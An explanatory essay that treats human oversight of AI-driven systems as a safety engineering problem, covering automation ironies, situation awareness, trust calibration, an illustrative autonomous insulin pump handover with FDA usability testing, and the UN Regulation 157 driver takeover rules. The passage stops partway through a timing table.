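# Safe interaction between people and AI systems as a safety engineering problem

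## Why the person is part of the safety problem

Safety engineers work out how a machine could hurt someone, and change the machine or the way people use it before it does. They have long worked mainly on aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. More recently, they have also begun to study machines that contain artificial intelligence (AI) and stay safe only if a person does the right thing at the right moment. For example, a driver has to take back the steering wheel when the car reaches a stretch of road it cannot handle, and a radiologist has to notice when the software has missed a tumour. Engineers call this person the operator, whatever their job. They can analyse the operator's role much as they would a brake or a valve, by asking how it might fail, specifying what it must achieve and testing whether it does.

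### From hazard to safety case

An invented example can explain the vocabulary. A warehouse runs a driverless truck that carries pallets at two metres a second. A camera and an image-recognition program detect people in front of the truck and apply the brakes. An attendant with a stop button stands at the end of the aisle.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. For the truck, one hazard is moving towards a person who is closer than its braking distance. Engineers distinguish this hazard from an accident because the person is still unharmed and may jump clear. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes a similar definition from the engineer Nancy Leveson and explains that it directs attention to states the system should never enter. Designers can often prevent those states, but they cannot control whether the person jumps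 clear.

Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. If the engineers judge the risk too high to accept, they write a safety requirement, which states what the machine, the operator or the organisation must do in a form that someone can check. "The truck shall drive carefully" is too vague to check, so they might instead write "The truck shall stop at least half a metre short of any person in the aisle."

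In verification, engineers check that they built the system to its specification. They might send the truck at a dummy five hundred times and measure the gap between them. In validation, they check that the system they specified does its job where people will use it. Suppose every dummy stood upright, but the warehouse staff often kneel to read labels on the lowest shelf. The truck could then pass verification and still run over someone who is kneeling. The safety case is the structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the truck is acceptably safe for this warehouse.

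The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this sequence and explains where machine learning makes it hard to follow. It is not clear how to write a formal specification of "there is a person in the picture". Engineers therefore rely on testing, but no set of test pictures covers everything that will appear in front of the camera. The National Academies committee concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that the design of the whole system has to allow for its mistakes.

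### A requirement placed on a person

The warehouse relies on the attendant to stop the truck when it fails to detect a person. The safety case will include a line such as "if the truck does not brake, the attendant presses stop". This is a safety requirement, and meeting it depends on how quickly the attendant reacts. If the attendant takes two seconds to notice the trouble and press the button, the truck travels four metres before the brakes act. With another metre for braking, the attendant can protect only people more than five metres away. Engineers can have a mechanical finger press the button ten thousand times and show that the motor cuts out every time. This is good evidence that the button works, but not that the attendant will be looking at the aisle at four in the morning, in the ninth week without an incident.

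Dobbe sets out Leveson's model of control, which breaks such a line into parts that engineers can test. Any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to change the system's state, a way to observe it, and a model of how the system behaves. A human controller also needs a model of the AI. The attendant therefore has to know what to prevent, reach a button that works, see both the truck and the person, and have some idea of when the camera fails. If any of these is missing, the attendant may do the wrong thing, do nothing, act at the wrong moment, or stop acting too soon.

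In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, apply this kind of analysis to handovers of control between machine and person. They treat a poor handover, in either direction, as a hazard in its own right. Their list of unsafe behaviour includes a person failing to watch for signs that they need to take over, taking over late or without knowing the state of the plant, or never finishing the takeover. The machine can also fail, for instance by signalling for help only once the process has entered its critical phase. The engineers cite a 2010 case at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American power station, where a switch of the control rods from automatic to manual control remained incomplete and power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

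Evidence that people can meet such requirements is scarce. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) looked for empirical studies, published between 2011 and April 2023, in which the intended users worked with an AI system in a safety-critical industry. Only 13 of the 481 articles they found qualified, though the search terms were narrow, so the true count is probably higher. More troubling than the small number of studies is that researchers most often asked users about their trust, perceptions and attitudes. An engineer cannot learn from a pilot's opinion of a warning system whether that pilot will catch its mistakes. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the professional body for this research, advises developers in *AI Guardrails for Human Use* to test the person and the AI together and to provide a safe fallback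 state.

When a person fails to meet a safety requirement, others tend to blame that person. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, whose job was to take over when needed, had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Dobbe uses the case to illustrate Leveson's rule that operator error is a product of the operator's work environment. On that view, Uber required the driver to take over but did too little to make that achievable.

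### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), who wrote mainly about industrial process plants, explained why competent people do this job badly. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks include monitoring whether the automatic control works and taking over when it does not.

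Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced plant operator moves the process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a novice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for this. An operator who has to respond at once to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

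Monitoring is no easier, because laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring is even harder when the computer has the job because it decides faster or better than a person. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

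Her advice depends on how much time there is. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A manual response is reasonable where the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with well-rehearsed actions, but only if they train often on a realistic simulator. The most successful automated systems, whose operators seldom have to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training. By this standard, the warehouse has given its attendant a task that should be automatic.

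### Losing track of the machine

Passive watchers lose situation awareness, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley defines as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, an older, rule-based kind of AI, and then had it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while the system worked normally made a large difference, and the researchers attributed the loss of awareness mostly to the shift from actively handling information to passively receiving it. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which a speaker presented at the National Academies in 2021, also found that awareness fell as the degree of automation rose, while the automation was working well.

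Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) generalises this into an "automation conundrum". The more of a job the machine does, and the more reliably it does it, the less likely its overseers are to know what matters and to be able to take over. If that is right, better AI will make takeovers rarer and harder. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a related concern from a workshop, where the patient-safety researcher David Bates said that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves. They may not notice the change, since a meta-analysis of 37 studies cited by Endsley found a very poor correlation between how aware people were and how aware they believed they were. AI that learns adds a further burden because its behaviour can change, leaving the operator with an outdated idea of what it can do.

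De Winter and Eisma argued in 2024 that situation awareness is an invalid construct, citing work in which measures of it correlated poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept using Endsley's review of 243 studies, though Endsley is not neutral in this debate. Of the studies with objective measures, 89% found that the measure predicted performance, with a mean correlation of 0.46. Awareness therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in performance (0.46² ≈ 0.21). It is worth measuring, but a safety case also needs a direct test of whether operators act in time.

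Mode confusion is a narrower failure, in which the operator is mistaken about what the machine is doing or responsible for. A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of behaviours and priorities, such as airplane mode on a phone. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, defines the resulting error as an action that would suit one mode, carried out while the machine is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, gives a possible example, the Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, that angle is a descent of just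 under 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been sinking almost four times as fast as they intended. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends a permanently visible sign of the current mode, clear notice of every change, and information about what will trigger the next one.

The engineering society SAE defines six levels of driving automation for cars, which settle who is responsible for what. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but at both levels the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may attend to something else, but must take over on demand. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its set conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Most systems on sale are Level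 2, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026). *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) reports that the first fully certified Level 3 system was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in 2022. The paper also finds the levels of limited practical value to drivers, who need to know what their job is from one moment to the next.

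### Trusting too much and too little

When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) classes the first case as "misuse", or over-reliance on automation, and the second as "disuse", or neglect of it. Both terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard to the effect on human performance.

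Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms. Even a good detector produces many of them when the dangerous condition is rare. Suppose the condition is present in one case in 1,000, and a detector sounds in 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. Over 100,000 cases, it will sound for 99 dangerous cases and 999 safe ones, so about ten in eleven alarms are false. An operator who learns from this experience to ignore the alarms is being reasonable, but will eventually ignore a real one.

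Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it. Calibrated trust matches the machine's capabilities, overtrust exceeds them, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See use "resolution" to describe how finely trust tracks capability. If the warehouse camera works far worse in dim light but the attendant trusts it almost equally by day and by night, resolution is poor. Telling the attendant to be more careful would not fix this, because it would lower trust at noon, when the camera works well, as much as at midnight.

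Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. According to Endsley, it can arise when people anchor on the AI's recommendation and gather further information with that recommendation already in mind. Experiments on reading medical images have measured the effect. Automation bias matters for a safety case because it makes the person's errors depend on the machine's.

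### What a second check is worth

A common argument for putting a person beside an AI is redundancy, since two imperfect checkers should catch more than either would alone. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this argument to defend AI assistants in laboratories against a benchmark whose creators had judged the models unsafe for scoring below 70% at identifying hazards. If a person spots 80% of hazards, an AI spots 70%, and their misses are independent, both will miss 6% of hazards (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06).

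That multiplication is valid only if the person is as alert to the hazards that the AI misses as to all the others. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI misses)

Now suppose the person trusts the AI, takes its silence as a sign that all is well, and so misses 60% of the hazards that the AI misses. Together they miss 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18% of hazards. This is three times the 6% they would miss if the person checked independently, although the AI is exactly as good as before. How much a person improves on the AI's own 30% miss rate therefore depends on the share of the AI's misses that the person also misses. The unaided person missed 20%, so adding the AI has reduced the laboratory's missed hazards by only two percentage points. If the person misses more than two thirds (0.20 ÷ 0.30) of the hazards that the AI misses, the pair does worse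 than the person did alone.

The sum also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. If the person dismisses one in twenty of the hazards that the AI catches, the share of hazards that get through rises by 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5 percentage points, from 18% to 21.5%.

Radpour acknowledges both problems and describes correlated errors as the most dangerous situation, but expects the errors of an AI that only advises to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. Radpour doesn't measure this, and Endsley's point about anchoring is a reason to doubt it. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, but nobody could have calculated that gain from the separate scores of the clinicians and the software. To find the conditional figure, testers have to give people cases that the AI gets wrong, along with its output.

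### Taking over, relying and recovering

An operator's safety work, whether with an infusion pump or a software agent, consists of taking over from the machine, relying on it to the right degree, and recovering from error. A takeover has a time limit, which can be seconds for a car on a motorway. Misplaced reliance may go unnoticed, as when a radiologist agrees with a wrong reading and moves on to the next patient. Error recovery means detecting that the machine or the person has gone wrong and returning to a safe state. It depends heavily on what the designers have provided. Leveson's principles, in Dobbe's account, call for several paths to a safe state in case a mistake blocks one. Operators should be able to act in small steps, with time and feedback between them, and to notice a reversible error before it does unacceptable harm.

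## An autonomous infusion pump: finding interaction hazards and writing requirements

An infusion pump pushes fluid or medicine into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. On most wards, a nurse programs the rate from a prescription, and the pump keeps to that rate. An autonomous pump would choose the rate itself, for example by monitoring an intensive-care patient's blood sugar and giving more or less insulin, the hormone that lowers it. The nurse's job would then be much like that of the attendant in the warehouse.

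The SAM project studied that job before hospitals could buy such a pump. In the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the project team describes examining the clinical system around the pump in four scenarios with different levels of automation. According to the Health Research Authority's *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)*, the project planned to analyse a prototype that ran on simulated data and treated no patients.

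There is a case for automating this work. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites 56,000 reported incidents with intravenous infusions and a study that found errors in up to 60% of infusions, though that count includes minor faults such as incomplete labels. Automatic insulin controllers already exist for people with type 1 diabetes, most of whom are awake and can tell when they feel unwell, whereas many intensive-care patients are sedated. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) still treat AI in hospital pumps as a prospect in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, but *Transport physics‐informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps* presents software that coordinates several pumps delivering different drugs to one patient.

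### The ward as nurses run it

The SAM team worked with a 20-bed intensive care unit in a teaching hospital in the English Midlands. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes how the unit runs. It generally has one nurse per patient, and doctors are routinely present. Doctors prescribe on paper. Nurses enter the rate, time and dose into "smart" pumps, which compare them with limits in a built-in drug library. A second nurse should check each infusion before it starts. After that, the patient's nurse responds to alarms and looks at the infusion every hour.

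In practice the work is less orderly. A very sick patient may have 10 to 20 infusions at once and only a few lines into the body, and some drugs cannot share a line. Nurses take breaks, fetch equipment and help in emergencies while a colleague at the next bed watches their patient. Doctors leave the ward for emergencies elsewhere. A sudden rise in blood sugar can move insulin from the bottom of a nurse's list of priorities to the top.

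### Three ways to look for hazards

Engineers could test the pump's algorithm on recorded data from thousands of patients without finding any of these interaction hazards. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) write in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that safety assurance still often stops at technical criteria such as overall performance. SAM instead used three methods that start from the clinical work.

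The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, describes a system by its functions, such as "order the medication" or "program the pump". Analysts record six aspects of each function: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what governs it and how much time it has. The output of one function feeds an aspect of another, so variation in one function can affect others. "Resonance" occurs when several ordinary variations combine to produce a large effect.

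Furniss and colleagues found 38 functions in seven areas of work. They built the model in roughly monthly meetings between September 2018 and May 2019, and walked through the process on the ward twice. Much of the practice they found departs from the written procedure for a good reason. In an emergency a doctor orders a drug aloud and writes the prescription afterwards. When an infusion is about to run out, a nurse may continue it, expecting an order. The rule that nurses check each other's work conflicts with the rule that they stay with their own patient, so two nurses often do the double check together, which makes it less independent, or do it after the infusion has started. Nurses sometimes use a vein access point in poor condition because delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

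A designer who knew only the written procedure might build a pump that won't give insulin until it has an electronic prescription and two signatures, even in an emergency. Less obvious hazards come from combinations of actions. Suppose a nurse runs insulin through a poor IV line because the good ones are in use, and some of it leaks into the surrounding tissue. The patient's blood sugar keeps rising, so the pump raises the rate. During the nurse's break, a covering colleague moves the insulin to a better line, where the raised rate takes full effect. The patient's blood sugar then falls dangerously low, although each person did something normal and no part of the pump broke.

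The model is limited because the people who built it were also its subjects, and it covers only one ward with conventional pumps. It also doesn't include how often each variation occurs, so designers can use it to identify situations to plan for but not to judge which are common.

In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), analysts break a task into steps and check each step against a standard list of errors, such as omitting it, doing it too late, or doing the right thing to the wrong object. For each credible error they note the consequence, whether a later step would reveal it, how likely and how serious it is, and what would prevent it. To take over insulin from an autonomous pump, a nurse might have to hear the alarm, find the right pump, read the reason for the alarm, check the line, set a new rate and confirm the takeover. The nurse could do the right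 thing to the wrong object by changing the rate on another pump around the bed. If the nurse omits the confirmation, the pump may replace the new rate at its next blood sugar reading while the nurse believes it has stopped adjusting the rate. The designers can prevent this mode confusion by making one action both set the new rate and complete the takeover.

SHERPA depends on an accurate list of steps, and a list taken from the procedure manual would not match the work people actually do. FRAM describes how that work is done. Furniss and colleagues deliberately left SHERPA's error types out of their FRAM analysis, because calling something a failure discourages people from asking why it happens. For example, a quick double check lets a nurse stay with a patient, but calling it a lapse could hide that reason. The designer of an autonomous pump still eventually has to decide which variations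 the pump will permit.

The third method was NHS Digital's SMART approach, in which analysts draw each hazard as a bow-tie diagram. The hazard is at the knot, such as "the pump is giving insulin that does not control the patient's blood sugar". Causes fan out to the left, such as an infection, a leaking line or a faulty sensor. Consequences fan out to the right, including hours of high blood sugar or a sudden low. Analysts draw a barrier on each path for everything that should interrupt it, so a path with only one barrier is easy to see. The diagram can mislead when barriers depend on people. The nurse's hourly check on the left and the nurse's response to the alarm on the right look like two separate barriers, but both fail if the nurse is on a break. The barriers do not fail independently, and the same is true of a person and an AI who miss the same hazards.

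### Four questions about a handover, and three other concerns

The project turned its findings into a short guide for designers, the University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*. The guide's example of a handover involves a patient whose blood sugar does not respond enough to the insulin. The pump has to detect that it is approaching the limit of what it can manage, and its designers have to decide when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over, and how. In the example, the pump predicts that it will lose control, puts an alert on the electronic health record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can see the reason for the handover, the pump's record of the insulin given so far and its forecast.

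The guide calls the adjustments that FRAM identifies "performance variability". In its example, a nurse gets a verbal order for insulin, but the pump requires an electronic one. The pump accepts a manual override and keeps reminding the doctor to complete the order. This lets the ward keep its workaround, but somebody could also use the override by mistake.

For automation bias, the guide gives the example of a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, who needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has managed such patients before but this time fails to detect this need. The guide relies on the pump's explanation of its decision and the nurse's training to reveal the mistake. The explanation helps only if it includes the part of the decision that is wrong. If the screen shows the pump's target range, the nurse can see that it is too wide for this patient, but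 a fluent explanation of why the current rate suits that range would hide the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises that changing the design usually works better than training, because training depends on memory. Experiments with clinicians who read medical images with AI help give further reason not to assume that the nurse will notice the mistake.

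The remaining concern is supervision. The nurse has to know how to load a syringe and how to tell when the pump is leaving the conditions it was built for. The guide describes a pump that estimates a 70% probability that the patient needs a different insulin scale and a 30% probability that the patient should stay on the current one. The pump changes the scale and lights an "uncertainty marker". If those probabilities are accurate, three in ten such changes are wrong. The example doesn't specify what the nurse should do when the marker lights, or how soon. If a wrong scale could harm the patient before the next hourly check, the pump should request the nurse's approval before changing the scale.

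### When insulin stops working

The requirements below are based on the handover example. They are an illustration with invented numbers, and neither the SAM team nor a manufacturer has proposed them.

A doctor sets an upper limit of 14 millimoles of sugar per litre of blood, above which a person must be in charge. The patient's level is 11 at noon, 12 at one o'clock and 13 at two, even though the pump has raised the insulin dose each time. At this pace it will reach 14 at three. A nurse may need 10 minutes to arrive and work out what is wrong, and a doctor another 20 to answer and change the treatment. The pump must therefore issue its transition demand, the signal that a person must take back control, by half past two.

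The pump takes a reading only once an hour, however, so two o'clock is its last chance to alert the staff in time. It has to alert them whenever it predicts that the patient will pass the limit within the next 90 minutes: 60 until the next reading and 30 for people to act. At one o'clock the limit was 120 minutes away, so the pump could wait until two, which leaves the staff 60 minutes to act. With a sensor that took readings every five minutes, the pump would need to forecast only 35 minutes ahead instead of 90. Shorter forecasts are usually more accurate, so a better sensor should also mean fewer false alarms.

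| Matter | Illustrative requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the limit | After each reading, the pump shall issue a transition demand if it predicts that blood sugar will pass the doctor's limit within 90 minutes. It shall miss at most 1 in 100 such cases and raise at most one false demand per patient per week. | Run the software on recorded and simulated patients, including some with sepsis and some with leaking lines. |
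| Alarm | The demand shall sound at the bedside and on the nurse's handset, with a tone that no other device on the ward uses, until someone acknowledges it. | Measure the sound; then trigger it in a simulated ward while other pumps are alarming. |
| Recipient | The demand shall go to the patient's own nurse, after three minutes to the covering nurse, and after six to the nurse in charge and the doctor on call. | Trigger it while the patient's nurse is on a break. |
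| Information shown | One screen shall show why the pump is asking, six hours of blood sugar and insulin, the forecast, the current rate and a prompt to check the line. Within a minute, the nurse shall be able to say why the pump wants help and who controls the insulin. | Ask nurses both questions during a simulation. |
| Transfer of control | The pump shall keep control until the nurse sets a rate or presses "take over", and shall then leave the rate alone until a person hands control back. | Interrupt nurses halfway through the takeover. |
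| Nobody comes | Ten minutes after an unanswered demand, the pump shall change to a fallback rate that the doctor set in advance. It shall not exceed that rate, shall keep sounding the alarm, and shall stop the insulin if blood sugar falls below a set lower limit. | Simulate a patient who begins to respond to insulin again while nobody is there. |

The last requirement is the hardest to write, and York's four questions do not cover it. A warehouse truck can simply stop, but if the pump stops, the patient's blood sugar climbs further. If the pump keeps raising the rate, the patient may get far too much insulin once the cause of the rise has passed. Only a doctor who knows the patient can choose the least bad rate, so the requirement gives the doctor part of the work before anything has gone wrong.

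Unlike York's example, the alarm requirement does not use the health record, because an alert sent that way would reach nobody at a hospital that hasn't connected its pumps to its electronic records. Mamdani and colleagues estimate that 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected them.

### Testing the requirements with nurses

Engineers can check the prediction requirement without involving a nurse, on as many simulated patients as they like. Most of the other requirements depend on what people do. For these, the international standard is IEC 62366-1, on usability engineering for medical devices. Under it, a manufacturer describes the users and the setting, identifies situations in which a mistake could cause harm, designs against them, and tests the design with users. FDA's guidance follows the same steps but is not binding.

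Both begin with errors on critical tasks, which FDA defines as tasks that would or could cause serious harm if the user did them wrongly or not at all. Finding the right pump, understanding the request and completing the takeover would all qualify. FDA advises manufacturers to judge use errors mainly by their severity, because their likelihood is very hard to estimate and many come as a surprise when people first try the device.

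Formative tests take place during development, while the design can still change. A few nurses try a prototype, the designers watch where they hesitate, and a few more nurses try the next version. Formative tests usually involve five to eight people, according to Outsourced Pharma (2019), which draws on IEC 62366-2, the standard's companion guide.

The final test, which the standard calls summative evaluation and FDA calls human factors validation, uses the finished design. FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. For this pump, that would probably mean at least 15 nurses, who take over from it, and 15 doctors, who set its limits. Participants should not be the manufacturer's employees. They should get the same training as real users, then wait between an hour and a few days before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. The test should include rare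 situations if a mistake in them could cause serious harm. Observers record errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers in time, and afterwards ask each participant what happened. If a serious error occurs, FDA does not accept a promise of more training or a clearer manual without evidence that it works.

A recent test of a conventional pump gives an idea of the results. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 12 nurses carry out 12 tasks in a simulated intensive care unit. Two of the tasks were responding to unexpected alarms, which a researcher triggered by putting an air bubble in the line and, later, unplugging the pump. The nurses took an average of 94 seconds to deal with the bubble and 37 seconds to deal with the power cut. Across all tasks, observers counted 79 difficult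 operations, 9 near misses and 36 failures. Many of the failures occurred when nurses fitted the pump to its stand. Yet the nurses generally found the pump user-friendly and thought they were unlikely to make programming errors.

### What fifteen people can show

Suppose each nurse has the same probability *p* of making a certain error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 15 makes it is

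1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵

A test with 15 nurses has a 79% chance of showing an error with a 10% rate at least once (1 − 0.90¹⁵), but only a 14% chance for an error with a 1% rate (1 − 0.99¹⁵). A test with no errors doesn't rule out a common error either. If 18% of nurses failed to complete the takeover, all 15 would still succeed in about one test in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% error, the manufacturer would need to test 299 nurses.

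FDA bases its figure of 15 on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never fewer than 90%. The 97% isn't comparable to the 14%, because a problem counted as known only if at least one of the 60 people had run into it. A problem that affects 1% of users had a 45% chance of being counted (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

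Manufacturers cannot make up for a small number of nurses by giving each one the alarm ten times, because after the second alarm the nurse expects a third. FDA says that the assumptions behind such formulas do not hold, because people differ in skill and one problem can lead to another. It treats the final test as a way to find the causes of errors and sets no pass mark for error rates. A test with fifteen nurses can reveal that the takeover button looks like the button that silences the alarm, but it cannot support a claim in a safety case that nurses take over correctly 99 times in 100.

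The test also doesn't reproduce the long periods a nurse may go without a transition demand. A participant knows that something will happen within the hour, while a nurse on the ward may have gone two months without one. By then, as Bainbridge would predict, both the skill of setting insulin by hand and the habit of checking the pump may have faded. SAM's recommendations include training to maintain such core skills.

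### After the pump reaches the ward

The missing rates have to come from data on real use. If each bed in a 20-bed unit produced one transition demand a week, the unit would pass 299 demands in 15 weeks. Over a year it would have about 1,040 demands, and a 1% rate of failure to take over would produce about ten failures. The pump can log every demand, who answered it, how long they took and what they changed. Manufacturers need the total number of demands as well as the number of failures, because ten failures in a thousand demands is a rate of 1%, but ten in fifty is 20%.

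They cannot rely on staff reports alone for this. *Beyond Human Error* (Yun and van Zundert, 2026) reports that voluntary reporting misses about 98% of medication errors in intensive care, compared with direct observation. The paper suggests also measuring rescues, meaning the proportion of risks that staff or equipment intercept before the patient comes to harm. Logs can miss problems too. If the pump should have asked for help but did not, and the nurse noticed nothing, the log shows nothing unusual. Finding those cases takes an independent record, such as laboratory blood tests that someone compares with the pump's decisions.

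FDA revised its advice twice in 2026. In August it issued a new version of *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), the first revision since 2016. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, lists the changes as updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a model report. None affects the advice to test at least 15 people per group, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) finds the core expectations unchanged.

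The other document matters more for a pump that runs on AI. In the July briefing on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained how much evidence a manufacturer should submit under rules that took effect on 1 August. FDA expects a new validation study if the maker of an implanted infusion pump replaces the doctor's monochrome programmer with a colour touchscreen. A conclusion and a short summary are enough if the maker of software that detects growths in the gut improves its algorithm without changing the user interface.

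An improved algorithm in an insulin pump could change the nurse's job without changing any of the buttons. The pump might alert the nurse for help half as often, or fail with a different kind of patient. By analogy with the gut software, the manufacturer could argue that the interface is the same and submit only the summary. FDA could answer that its definition of a user interface includes alarms and the device's operating logic, so changing when the pump alerts the nurse changes the interface. The officials stressed that the categories govern only what a manufacturer submits, and that the manufacturer must still decide under its own procedures when to test. For this pump, a sensible procedure would repeat the takeover test whenever an update changes when the pump alerts the nurse or which patients it fails on.

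## Handing a car back to its driver on the motorway

A driver on a motorway has only seconds to take over from the car, whereas the nurse in the insulin example had an hour to take over from the pump. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second. At Level 3, the car drives itself and alerts the driver when they need to take over, so the driver may be watching a film when the alert comes.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the most detailed specification of such a handover. It sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. Drivers may use them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h. The 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must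 be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop without the driver's help.

Nearly all the requirements apply to the car. While the system is on, it must do the whole driving task, handle its own failures, and avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. National traffic law determines what the driver may do in the meantime.

### Checking that somebody can take over

If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a transition demand. A driver who stays in the seat may still be asleep, so the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs, each within the last 30 seconds, that the driver can respond. The regulation's examples include blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver operates. When the car can no longer confirm two signs,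 it must warn the driver at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a transition demand.

Suppose a driver at 130 km/h loses consciousness just after the car has confirmed both signs. Under these limits, up to 30 seconds may pass before the warning, another 15 before the transition demand, 10 more before the car starts to brake, and 9 while it brakes to a standstill. The unconscious driver could travel about 2.1 kilometres in those 64 seconds. Manufacturers may make the car react sooner, and have good reason to if a camera detects closed eyes. The car also drives normally for most of that time, so the delay does harm only if the car needs help during it.

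Signs such as blinking and shifting in the seat show that a driver is awake, but not that the driver knows what is happening on the road. A driver absorbed in a film does both, and so counts as available under the regulation while having almost no situation awareness. The driver has to gain that awareness after the demand to take over.

### From the demand to the stop

A car can issue a transition demand for a planned event, such as the driver's exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. For an unplanned event or a failure, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

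The demand combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Any film on the car's own screen must stop at once, though one on the driver's phone will keep playing. Within four seconds the car must intensify the demand and add a warning that the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.

Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. It must also operate equipment such as the wipers, demister and lights, so that the driver does not take over behind a fogged windscreen.

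If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, such as a loss of braking or electrical power, it may start the manoeuvre at once. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It has to stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or the lane it is already in. The driver can take over at any point. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and stays off until the driver next starts the engine, which gives drivers a reason not to ignore demands.

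For a driver who never responds, the earliest permitted timetable looks like this, assuming that the car holds its speed until it begins to brake:

| Time after the demand | What the car does | Distance covered from 130 km/h | Distance covered from 60 km/h |
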